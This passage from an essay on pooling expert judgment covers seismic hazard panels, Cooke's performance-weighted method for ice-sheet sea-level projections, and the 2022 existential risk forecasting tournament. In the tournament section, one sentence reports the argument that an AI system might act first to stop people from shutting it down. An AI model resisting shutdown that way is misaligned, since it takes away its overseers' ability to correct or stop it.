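Here N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude m or more, and a and b are constants for the zone. In the 1980s Livermore had asked for a and b and the uncertainty in each. Small errors in the two can combine to give absurd results at large magnitudes. For example, if a is 3 and b is 0.9, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more occurs about once in 2,000 years. If a is 3.5 and b is 0.8, it occurs about once in 126 years. But the second pair implies two earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while the first implies one every four years. A few decades of instrument records would show which was wrong.

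In the new interviews, Livermore asked each expert directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes and showed them how their answers compared with the historical record. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank. Livermore also held a workshop on recent ground-motion research and questioned the ground-motion experts again. Sobel reports that the mean probability of shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates alone reduced it by a factor of 5, and the new ground-motion estimates by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Livermore's results then differed from EPRI's by only small factors. Much of the original disagreement came from how Livermore had asked its questions, which no pooling formula could have revealed.

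### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members included seismologists, engineers and a specialist in decision analysis. The sponsors first wanted it to reconcile the two studies, but it soon turned to designing a better method. The members concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that such studies differ mainly because of their procedures, not their earth science.

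The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee thought earlier studies had confused several jobs. A proponent argues for one model, as scientists normally do. An evaluator considers all the models and judges how much credence each deserves. A resource expert supplies particular knowledge, such as a map of nearby faults. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person may do more than one of these jobs during a study, but everyone should always know which one that person is doing.

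The committee defined four levels of study so that sponsors could match the effort to the importance and difficulty of a question. At Level 1, an integrator weighs the published models. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the models' proponents. In the committee's example, a geologist believes that large earthquakes strike the Wabash Valley, in the Midwest, every 250 to 500 years. The integrator would ask how the geologist dated the past earthquakes, what showed that they were large, and what other specialists thought. At Level 3, the integrator brings the proponents together to debate. Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators and a technical facilitator/integrator, who runs the discussions and is responsible for the result. A team of two or three people usually fills this last role.

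At Level 4 the facilitator chooses the questions and the panel, makes sure everyone understands the questions the same way, and trains the panel in giving probabilities. The experts then discuss the models and data at workshops, and the facilitator also interviews each of them alone. In the first stage of the interviews, the experts give their own best estimates and uncertainties. In the second, they estimate what the whole community of specialists would conclude if all its members had the same information and had joined the same discussions. An expert can therefore say "my estimate is lower than most of my colleagues' would be" and defend both figures.

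The second stage reflects the committee's unusual aim. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of the longer report, say that an integrator should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the informed community's interpretations. The result should show where opinion is concentrated, how it is distributed and how far it extends, whereas a vote would select one model and discard the rest. The experts can disagree about the right model, and even about the right probabilities, as long as they agree that the final distribution fairly represents their field. The committee considered this kind of agreement much easier to reach.

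A trial workshop on ground motion supported this. Budnitz and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one, but gave very similar weights when asked to divide weight among all the models. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." One workshop organised by the committee itself is weak evidence for the procedure, but the result suggests that asking experts for one answer can exaggerate their disagreement.

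### Rival models as weighted branches

Analysts usually record the weights in a logic tree. Each uncertain choice is a fork with one branch for each rival model, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. Every path through the tree is a complete set of assumptions and produces its own hazard estimate. A path's weight is the product of its branches' weights.

The following invented tree has two forks. In the first, large earthquakes either happen only in one known zone (weight 0.7) or could happen anywhere along the coast (0.3). In the second, shaking fades with distance either quickly (0.8) or slowly (0.2).

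| Large earthquakes | Shaking fades | Weight of path | Yearly probability of damaging shaking | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known zone only | Quickly | 0.56 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Known zone only | Slowly | 0.14 | 4 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Anywhere | Quickly | 0.24 | 10 in 100,000 | 41% |
| Anywhere | Slowly | 0.06 | 40 in 100,000 | 41% |

The mean is 5.9 in 100,000 and the median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is still a linear pool, so a path with a weight of only 0.06 contributes two-fifths of it. But the tree shows where the mean comes from. If new evidence ruled out large earthquakes outside the known zone, the mean would fall to 1.6 in 100,000, and if it proved that they could happen anywhere, it would rise to 16 in 100,000. The first fork therefore matters most to anyone whose decision depends on the mean, and the sponsors can see which research would be most useful.

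A logic tree shows only the disagreements that its builders include as forks. Two experts may give a branch different weights because one rejects a whole class of evidence, and averaging the weights would hide this, just as averaging probabilities does. The written reasons for the weights are therefore as important as the tree.

### Later studies

One of the first large applications was at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed national store for high-level nuclear waste. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2006) call this Level 4 study the most complicated analysis of its kind up to that time. In 2012 the NRC issued more practical guidance, under which integrators were now to represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations" instead of the views of the informed community. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*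 (Xing and Morrow, 2024) covers the use of expert judgment in risk decisions more generally.

The committee's test of its method was whether independent groups using it would get comparable results, meaning results that overlap within their uncertainty. The test is lenient, because wide ranges overlap easily. It has also been hard to apply, because the old rivals began to work together. In 2012 the NRC, DOE and EPRI published a joint model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, the model used earthquake and geological data from 1568 to 2008, and the NRC asked plants to reassess their hazard with it after the Fukushima disaster. A joint model prevents another public clash between two official answers, but it leaves no independent result to compare it with.

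In *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, McGuire (2012) measured how imprecise the mean hazard was in past studies that had relied on several teams of experts. He used the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeatedly draws new samples from the original one. This can show how much a result depends on who was on the panel, but it cannot detect an error that all the teams share.

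The estimates have changed despite agreement among specialists. The NRC's rules for new plants used a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, the median chance across 29 existing sites that shaking would exceed the design level. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 raised this to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion modelling. The committee had hoped its results would last five to ten years unless important new information arrived, so the change does not count against its procedure, but it does show that a faithful summary of what specialists believe can be wrong by a factor of six.

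### Who decides what is defensible

An integrator who decides which interpretations are legitimate also has a standard of evidence, and may impose it on everyone else. This is a serious worry because of how the committee treats outliers. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the others' and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. An expert with a different standard of evidence could meet this definition without having made a mistake. At Yucca Mountain, the organisers could also remove a panel member who promoted only one theory or refused to "be guided by the data".

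The committee illustrates the integrator's role with this kind of disagreement. Two experts give different distributions because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other considers it irrelevant. They understand each other's arguments but still disagree. After studying their arguments, the integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values of the quantity in question but cannot be dismissed at moderate ones. The integrator then constructs a new distribution that no fixed weighting of the experts' two distributions would produce.

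Budnitz and colleagues reply that the integrator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the science. In their example, the integrator shows the new curve to both experts, considers their objections, and publishes it with the original curves and arguments so that others can judge. Independent reviewers also follow the work. More importantly, the integrator has to ask whether a view is representative of the field, which is a different question from whether it is correct.

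They illustrate the difference with an expert in an earlier study who had treated earthquakes of the highest intensity as certain throughout a large region. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this expert a fifth of the total weight. But if even the expert agrees that no more than one specialist in a hundred would take this view, its proper weight is a hundredth. In the earlier example with five ground-motion experts, the same change in weight would reduce the mean from 21 times the majority's figure to twice it.

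This answers the charge that integrators impose their personal standards, but the majority's standard still prevails. If the one specialist in a hundred is right, the procedure will give the wrong answer even when everyone follows it perfectly. The one-in-a-hundred figure is also only the panel's impression, since nobody surveys the other specialists. The committee notes that an expert with an unusually low estimate will probably have little effect on the mean, so there is no need to reduce that expert's weight. The arithmetic is sensible, but it means that an overconfident expert faces less pressure to justify a low estimate than a high one.

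The 2012 change of wording gives a well-argued minority view more protection, because such a view can be defensible even if few people hold it. But the change also weakens the committee's best reply, because an integrator who has to decide which views are defensible can no longer claim only to describe the field. The safeguards are then the written reasons and the reviewers.

### What made the problem tractable

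Before the committee met, Livermore and EPRI already used the same basic equation and many of the same earthquake records, and they ranked the sites in much the same order. An expert who gave an implausible rate for small earthquakes could compare it with the record and correct it. Nobody on either side argued that historical earthquakes were irrelevant or that physical models were inadmissible. The experts disagreed about how far to trust particular models where data were scarce, and weights express that kind of disagreement well.

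The NRC also needed a numerical estimate of the hazard at each plant to compare with the shaking the plant was designed for, and it could not wait for geologists to agree on why earthquakes happen in the eastern United States. It could use a distribution that the experts accepted as fair even though they still disagreed about the science. The regulator and the industry both needed a result that would withstand challenge in a licensing hearing, so they had reason to pay for a procedure that could cost a million dollars or more.

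Even here, the shared evidence covers only part of the question. Experts can use about 300 years of records to test an estimate of how often moderate earthquakes occur, but not an estimate of shaking expected once in 100,000 years. To estimate the latter, they have to extrapolate using largely the same models, so their agreement is only as reliable as those models.

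## Ice sheets and sea level: weighting experts by tested accuracy

The earthquake committee gave an unusual view less weight if few specialists shared it. Meanwhile, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how accurately they answer test questions. Climate scientists later used it to estimate how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, declined to put a probability on the most worrying possibility.

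### What the 2007 range left out

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow into the sea. Floating ice shelves can hold the glaciers back, so glaciers may speed up if the shelves collapse. In 2001 the IPCC thought it very unlikely that such rapid changes would accelerate sea-level rise this century. By its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the edges of the ice were thinning fast in Greenland, West Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula, and the models of the day lacked some of the processes responsible.

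The report's main table projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". For these figures, the IPCC assumed that the recent speeding-up of the glaciers would persist but get no worse. If it faded, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. The IPCC calculated that the top of the range would increase by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in proportion to global warming. The scientists did not say how likely any of these assumptions was. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes their explanation that understanding was "too limited" to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. In effect, the IPCC included a process in the range only if it could model that process adequately, and it treated measurements of thinning glaciers as enough to justify a warning but not to assign a probability.

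Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected in *The Limits of Consensus* that seeking consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then stick in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities are left out. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. The climate scientist James Hansen made a similar complaint about "scientific reticence" the same year. A letter in reply, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk.

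The table's heading disclosed the gap, but headings get lost when people copy numbers. A month after the table came out, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) was already correcting garbled accounts of it and warning that the 59 cm figure was incomplete. An engineer who reads the heading learns that something is missing but still has only the 59 cm figure to use in designing a sea wall.

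### How Cooke's classical model works

Cooke's method is called the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. The experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. One seed question in an early ice-sheet study asked how much ice per square metre Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

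For each question an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. (Some studies ask for five percentiles, which makes six intervals.) With N seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fall in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Then

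statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

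If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below their 5th percentile and about one above their 95th. The table compares three invented experts.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
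| Very overconfident | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |

For the very overconfident expert, the shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the statistic is 40 × [0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 40 × (1.075 − 0.324), or about 30. A calibrated expert would score this badly about once in 700,000 tests. The somewhat overconfident expert missed six times instead of the expected two and still scores 0.10, because 20 questions are too few to rule out bad luck. According to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022), the usual ten questions can reveal only gross differences.

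Experts could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this span that the expert's four intervals cover,

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

averaged over the questions. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width, to 45, 50 and 55, raises the score only to 1.76. The slow increase is deliberate, because Cooke wants calibration to dominate. Each expert's weight is proportional to

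calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

If the three experts have information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and the cutoff is 0.01, their weights are 84%, 16% and zero. Even without a cutoff, the very overconfident expert would get less than one part in 200,000 of the total weight.

The cutoff encourages honesty because, with it, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine how high the cutoff should be. Analysts can choose the value that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves one or two experts, or they can keep everyone who scores above 0.01 or 0.05.

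The final forecast is a linear pool of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead is easier but can produce a range that no expert expects. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 20 cm and another's is 80 to 100 cm, averaging the percentiles gives 40 to 60 cm. Two Dutch researchers had averaged percentiles when they re-analysed the early ice-sheet study, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. In 18 of 33 studies that used Cooke's model, the averaged percentiles did so poorly on the seed questions that a 5% significance test would reject them.

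### The 2018 ice-sheet panel

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 specialists in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. Cooke was one of the organisers. The experts answered 16 seed questions and then estimated snowfall, meltwater run-off and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They made these estimates for a world that warms by 2 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and then stabilises, and for one that warms by 5 °C. Because the temperatures were fixed, disagreements about how strongly the climate responds to emissions did not affect the answers.

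The experts also judged how strongly the processes were linked. For instance, they estimated how likely run-off was to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow from Greenland exceeded its own. If extremes tend to coincide, a very large total is more likely than it would be if the processes were independent. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%.

The organisers excluded two experts who had misread a definition or the baseline. Of the other 20, eight scored above the cutoff of 0.01, and two of those eight received 58% of the weight between them. The lowest score was about 1 in 70 million. Failing the test is common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

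The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, in centimetres. This includes the 7.6 cm they would add if they kept losing ice at the 2000–2010 rate. All rows except the top one come from adding that baseline to figures in the study's supplement.

| Who counts, and how | 2 °C: median | 2 °C: 95th percentile | 5 °C: median | 5 °C: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight who passed, weighted by performance | 26 | 81 | 51 | 178 |
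| The same eight, weighted equally | 25 | 83 | 54 | 187 |
| All 20, weighted equally, processes unlinked | 39 | 86 | 89 | 185 |
| Top two, weighted by performance, processes unlinked | 32 | 72 | 59 | 138 |

Once the thermal expansion of seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers are included, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise under 5 °C of warming is more than 2 metres.

Excluding the experts who failed changes the estimates a great deal, while the choice of weights for those who passed hardly affects them. With the processes unlinked, the median for 5 °C of warming is 89 cm if all 20 experts count equally. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) re-analysed the answers in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, and their figures give about 56 cm for the eight who passed, on the same assumption. The experts who failed therefore tended to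 expect more sea-level rise. The earlier panel had shown the same pattern: in an extended analysis of its answers for 3 °C of warming, the mean was 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights. Accepting the lower figures means trusting that the seed questions excluded the right experts.

The 2024 re-analysis modelled the links between processes in more detail, but the overall range changed little. It found that, with 5 °C of warming, the links raise the probability of the ice sheets adding more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 from 1% to almost 5%.

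Experts who scored well on the seed questions still disagreed about the future. For 5 °C, the two experts with the most weight gave mean contributions of 79 and 43 cm, not counting the baseline. The organisers also asked all 22 experts whether recent ice loss came mainly from natural variability or from outside influences such as human-caused warming. Some experts split their votes, and Bamber and colleagues report totals of 19.2 to 2.8 in favour of outside influences for Greenland and 11.2 to 10.8 in favour of natural variability for West Antarctica.

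Experts' forecasts plausibly depend heavily on what they think is causing the West Antarctic losses. If warming is causing them, more warming should bring more losses, but if they are mostly natural, recent trends are a much weaker guide to 2100. This split is not visible in the pooled figures, but it is reported in the supplement.

### Two ranges in the 2021 report

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC reported this kind of evidence separately from its main projection. The panel based its "likely" range, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, on processes that it could project with at least medium confidence. A chart adds wider ranges for a low- and a very high-emissions scenario. These include results from structured expert judgment and from models of marine ice-cliff instability, a hypothesis that tall ice cliffs exposed to the sea would collapse one after another. The panel had low confidence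 in this evidence, but warned that under high emissions such poorly understood processes could together add more than another metre to sea level by 2100.

For the wider range, the panel used a probability box, which sets outer limits around several distributions, instead of averaging the methods. If one method put the 83rd percentile at 1 metre and another at 1.6 metres, the box would extend to 1.6 metres, and the panel would not have to decide how much weight each method deserved. Another IPCC chart groups published projections by the evidence behind their ice-sheet estimates, so readers can see how the projections change when they include ice-cliff models or expert judgment. This shows the disagreement about evidence far more clearly than the 2007 table did, and more clearly than a pooled estimate could.

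The IPCC's approach does not resolve the disagreement. The panel gave no "very likely" range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, because the methods differed too much. Someone designing a flood barrier that must almost never fail needs such a range. Willy Aspinall, one of the elicitation's organisers, had warned in 2019 that looking only at the "likely" range could lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks. The climate scientists Horton and Grandey have since helped to develop a way of combining the model-based and expert projections into one probability distribution. That gives planners a high-end figure, but anyone combining the projections has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, which the IPCC had avoided doing.

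### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights should do well on the seed questions used to set them. In 53 of the 58 studies Cooke lists, the performance-weighted pool had a better combined score (calibration times information) on those questions than the equally weighted pool. A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result.

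The early attempts gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two other researchers found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that removing single questions is biased against performance weights, and give the example of a coin toss. One expert gives heads an 80% probability and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast gives tails 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, so the pooled forecast gives tails only 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the removed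 tail.

Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, trying every possible split. Averaged over these splits, performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tested many ways of splitting the questions too, and found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies.

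But the equally weighted pools were better calibrated on the held-out questions. Performance weights did better overall because their distributions were about twice as informative, which roughly means that their ranges were half as wide. Narrower ranges suit someone who needs a usable range and can tolerate a few more outcomes falling outside it, but they are less suitable for a coastal planner who worries mainly about those outcomes. The early ice-sheet panel was also one of the seven studies in which equal weights did better overall, though only by about 12%.

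These tests all show that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, but they don't show that those experts will be right about 2100.

### Who should write the test?

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that checking experts against known data can be difficult when the danger is a "never-before-observed" phenomenon with poorly understood causes. Questions about recent ice loss have clear answers, but they do not show who is right about a chain of collapsing ice cliffs. Questions about how ice sheets retreated in the distant past are more relevant, but their answers depend on interpreting geological traces, and experts who disagree about the future may disagree about those too. Questions about one step of the mechanism, such as how high an ice cliff can stand before it breaks, might be a reasonable compromise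 if researchers can measure the answer. In general, the more a seed question resembles the danger, the less likely it is to have an answer that everyone accepts.

The test mainly rewards experts for knowing the limits of their knowledge. On the 2018 panel, the person with the best calibration score also had the lowest information score on the seed questions, and received 28% of the weight. Such modesty is valuable in a forecast for 2100 and may well carry over from one question to another, but it is different from having the right theory. A specialist who understood ice cliffs better than anyone but was badly overconfident about glaciers in Iceland would receive no weight. Cooke replies that such experts are not "rejected", since the study still records their reasoning, but their probabilities do not affect the result.

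The choice of test questions also sets a standard for what counts as evidence. Suppose one expert judges satellite measurements well but is overconfident about geological evidence, and another has the opposite strengths. A test based on satellite data would give nearly all the weight to the first expert, and a test based on geology would give it to the second. Either result would look objective, because the same formula produces the weights and nobody chose them directly. The problem is worse when the experts come from different fields, as when forecasters' short-term accuracy is used as a guide to AI risk.

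Bamber and colleagues removed each seed question in turn to check whether any single one had driven their result. The pooled distribution changed much less than the experts differed from one another. The American and European panels, questioned separately, also gave similar answers. Both checks make it less likely that the result depended on a chance choice of questions or experts. But both panels answered the same 16 questions, so neither check shows what would have happened if another discipline had written the test. For a European study of nuclear accidents, the authorities in Brussels required two teams to recruit and question experts independently, and their results agreed closely. Few projects can afford that. A cheaper check would be to let each camp write half the seed questions and to publish the weights that each half produces.

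## The 2022 existential risk tournament

Cooke's method depends on test questions with known answers, and a forecast of human extinction by 2100 will not have an answer for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, suggested a partial substitute. He proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments as well as on ordinary accuracy. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute, to which he belongs, tried the idea in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute also paid participants to persuade each other, so the tournament tested whether months of argument could bring generalists and specialists closer to agreement.

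### How the tournament worked

From June to October 2022, 169 people worked on 172 questions, some resolving by 2024 and others as late as 2100. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it seems to have swapped the two figures, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. That would make 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

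In the first stage, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other, and in the last stage each team read a summary of another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

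### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The institute could reward accuracy only on questions due by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more by correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why this could encourage honest work. Suppose three people have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. The lazy answer is zero, and careful modelling gives 500 million. If all three expect the others to be lazy, they can all answer zero and win without doing any modelling. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful modelling to produce the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it as well.

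That last expectation is unrealistic when people disagree about what counts as evidence. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and their best answer is

report = (a × own estimate + b × expected average of the others) / (a + b)

Here a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and b is how much they care about the prize. If everyone has unbiased evidence of the same kind, forecasters expect the others to reach the same estimate they did, so their best answer is the honest one. But if a specialist believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best answer is 5.75%. A bigger prize would lower it further.

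The tournament got round this by asking forecasters for three figures, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute: their own estimate, a prediction of the experts' estimate, and a prediction of the superforecasters' estimate. Scores depended on the two predictions, which removed the reason to shade one's own estimate but also meant that nobody was rewarded directly for getting it right.

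Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Forecasters might copy each other's lack of effort, or friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance. Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other team has not seen. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article in an obscure language, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But large teams do not help when the other team has read an argument and rejected it.

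The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did somewhat better. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work harder on questions about the next month. The experiment could not show whether reciprocal scoring improves forecasts for 2100, and it did not involve two camps with different standards of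 evidence.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives median probabilities for 2100. The biological figures are sums of separate answers about natural and engineered pathogens. The institute collected these answers in a survey after the tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

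| Danger and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Pathogens, according to superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Both their figures and the AI experts' imply that an AI catastrophe would have roughly a one in five chance of ending in extinction, whereas a nuclear or pandemic catastrophe would almost never do so. The two groups' estimates of AI extinction risk differed eightfold, mostly because their estimates of the chance of any AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 5.6. Dividing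 one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. When the institute asked participants how they would divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The relative gap was much larger for earlier dates. The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, a factor of 200. For 2050 the factor was 37.

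Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Morris, writing with the institute, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI by 2100.

These figures are also less precise than they look. In a separate survey of the public by the institute, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested it. Morris notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities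 as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

By publishing separate medians, the institute made the disagreement visible. A single median would mostly have reflected the superforecasters, who outnumbered the AI experts by three to one. The teams also summarized their arguments in writing. According to Hadshar, those who gave low estimates doubted that making existing systems larger would be enough, and noted that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been poor. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. Those who gave high estimates replied that recent progress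 had exceeded expectations, that an AI system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once. But the summaries don't include how much weight each person gave to each argument, so they can't be used to determine which disagreement explains most of the gap.

### Does predicting other people's views show good judgment?

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. Hadshar notes that if this skill correlates with accuracy about the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

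There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion yet. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from earlier tournaments. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Anyone with an unusually high estimate who made this mistake would score poorly, even if the estimate was right.

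### The first answers

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Some of the clearest misses were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
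| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These results favour the experts' picture of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, but all four outcomes result from the same general improvement in language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single question.

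The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts' estimate was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

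Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

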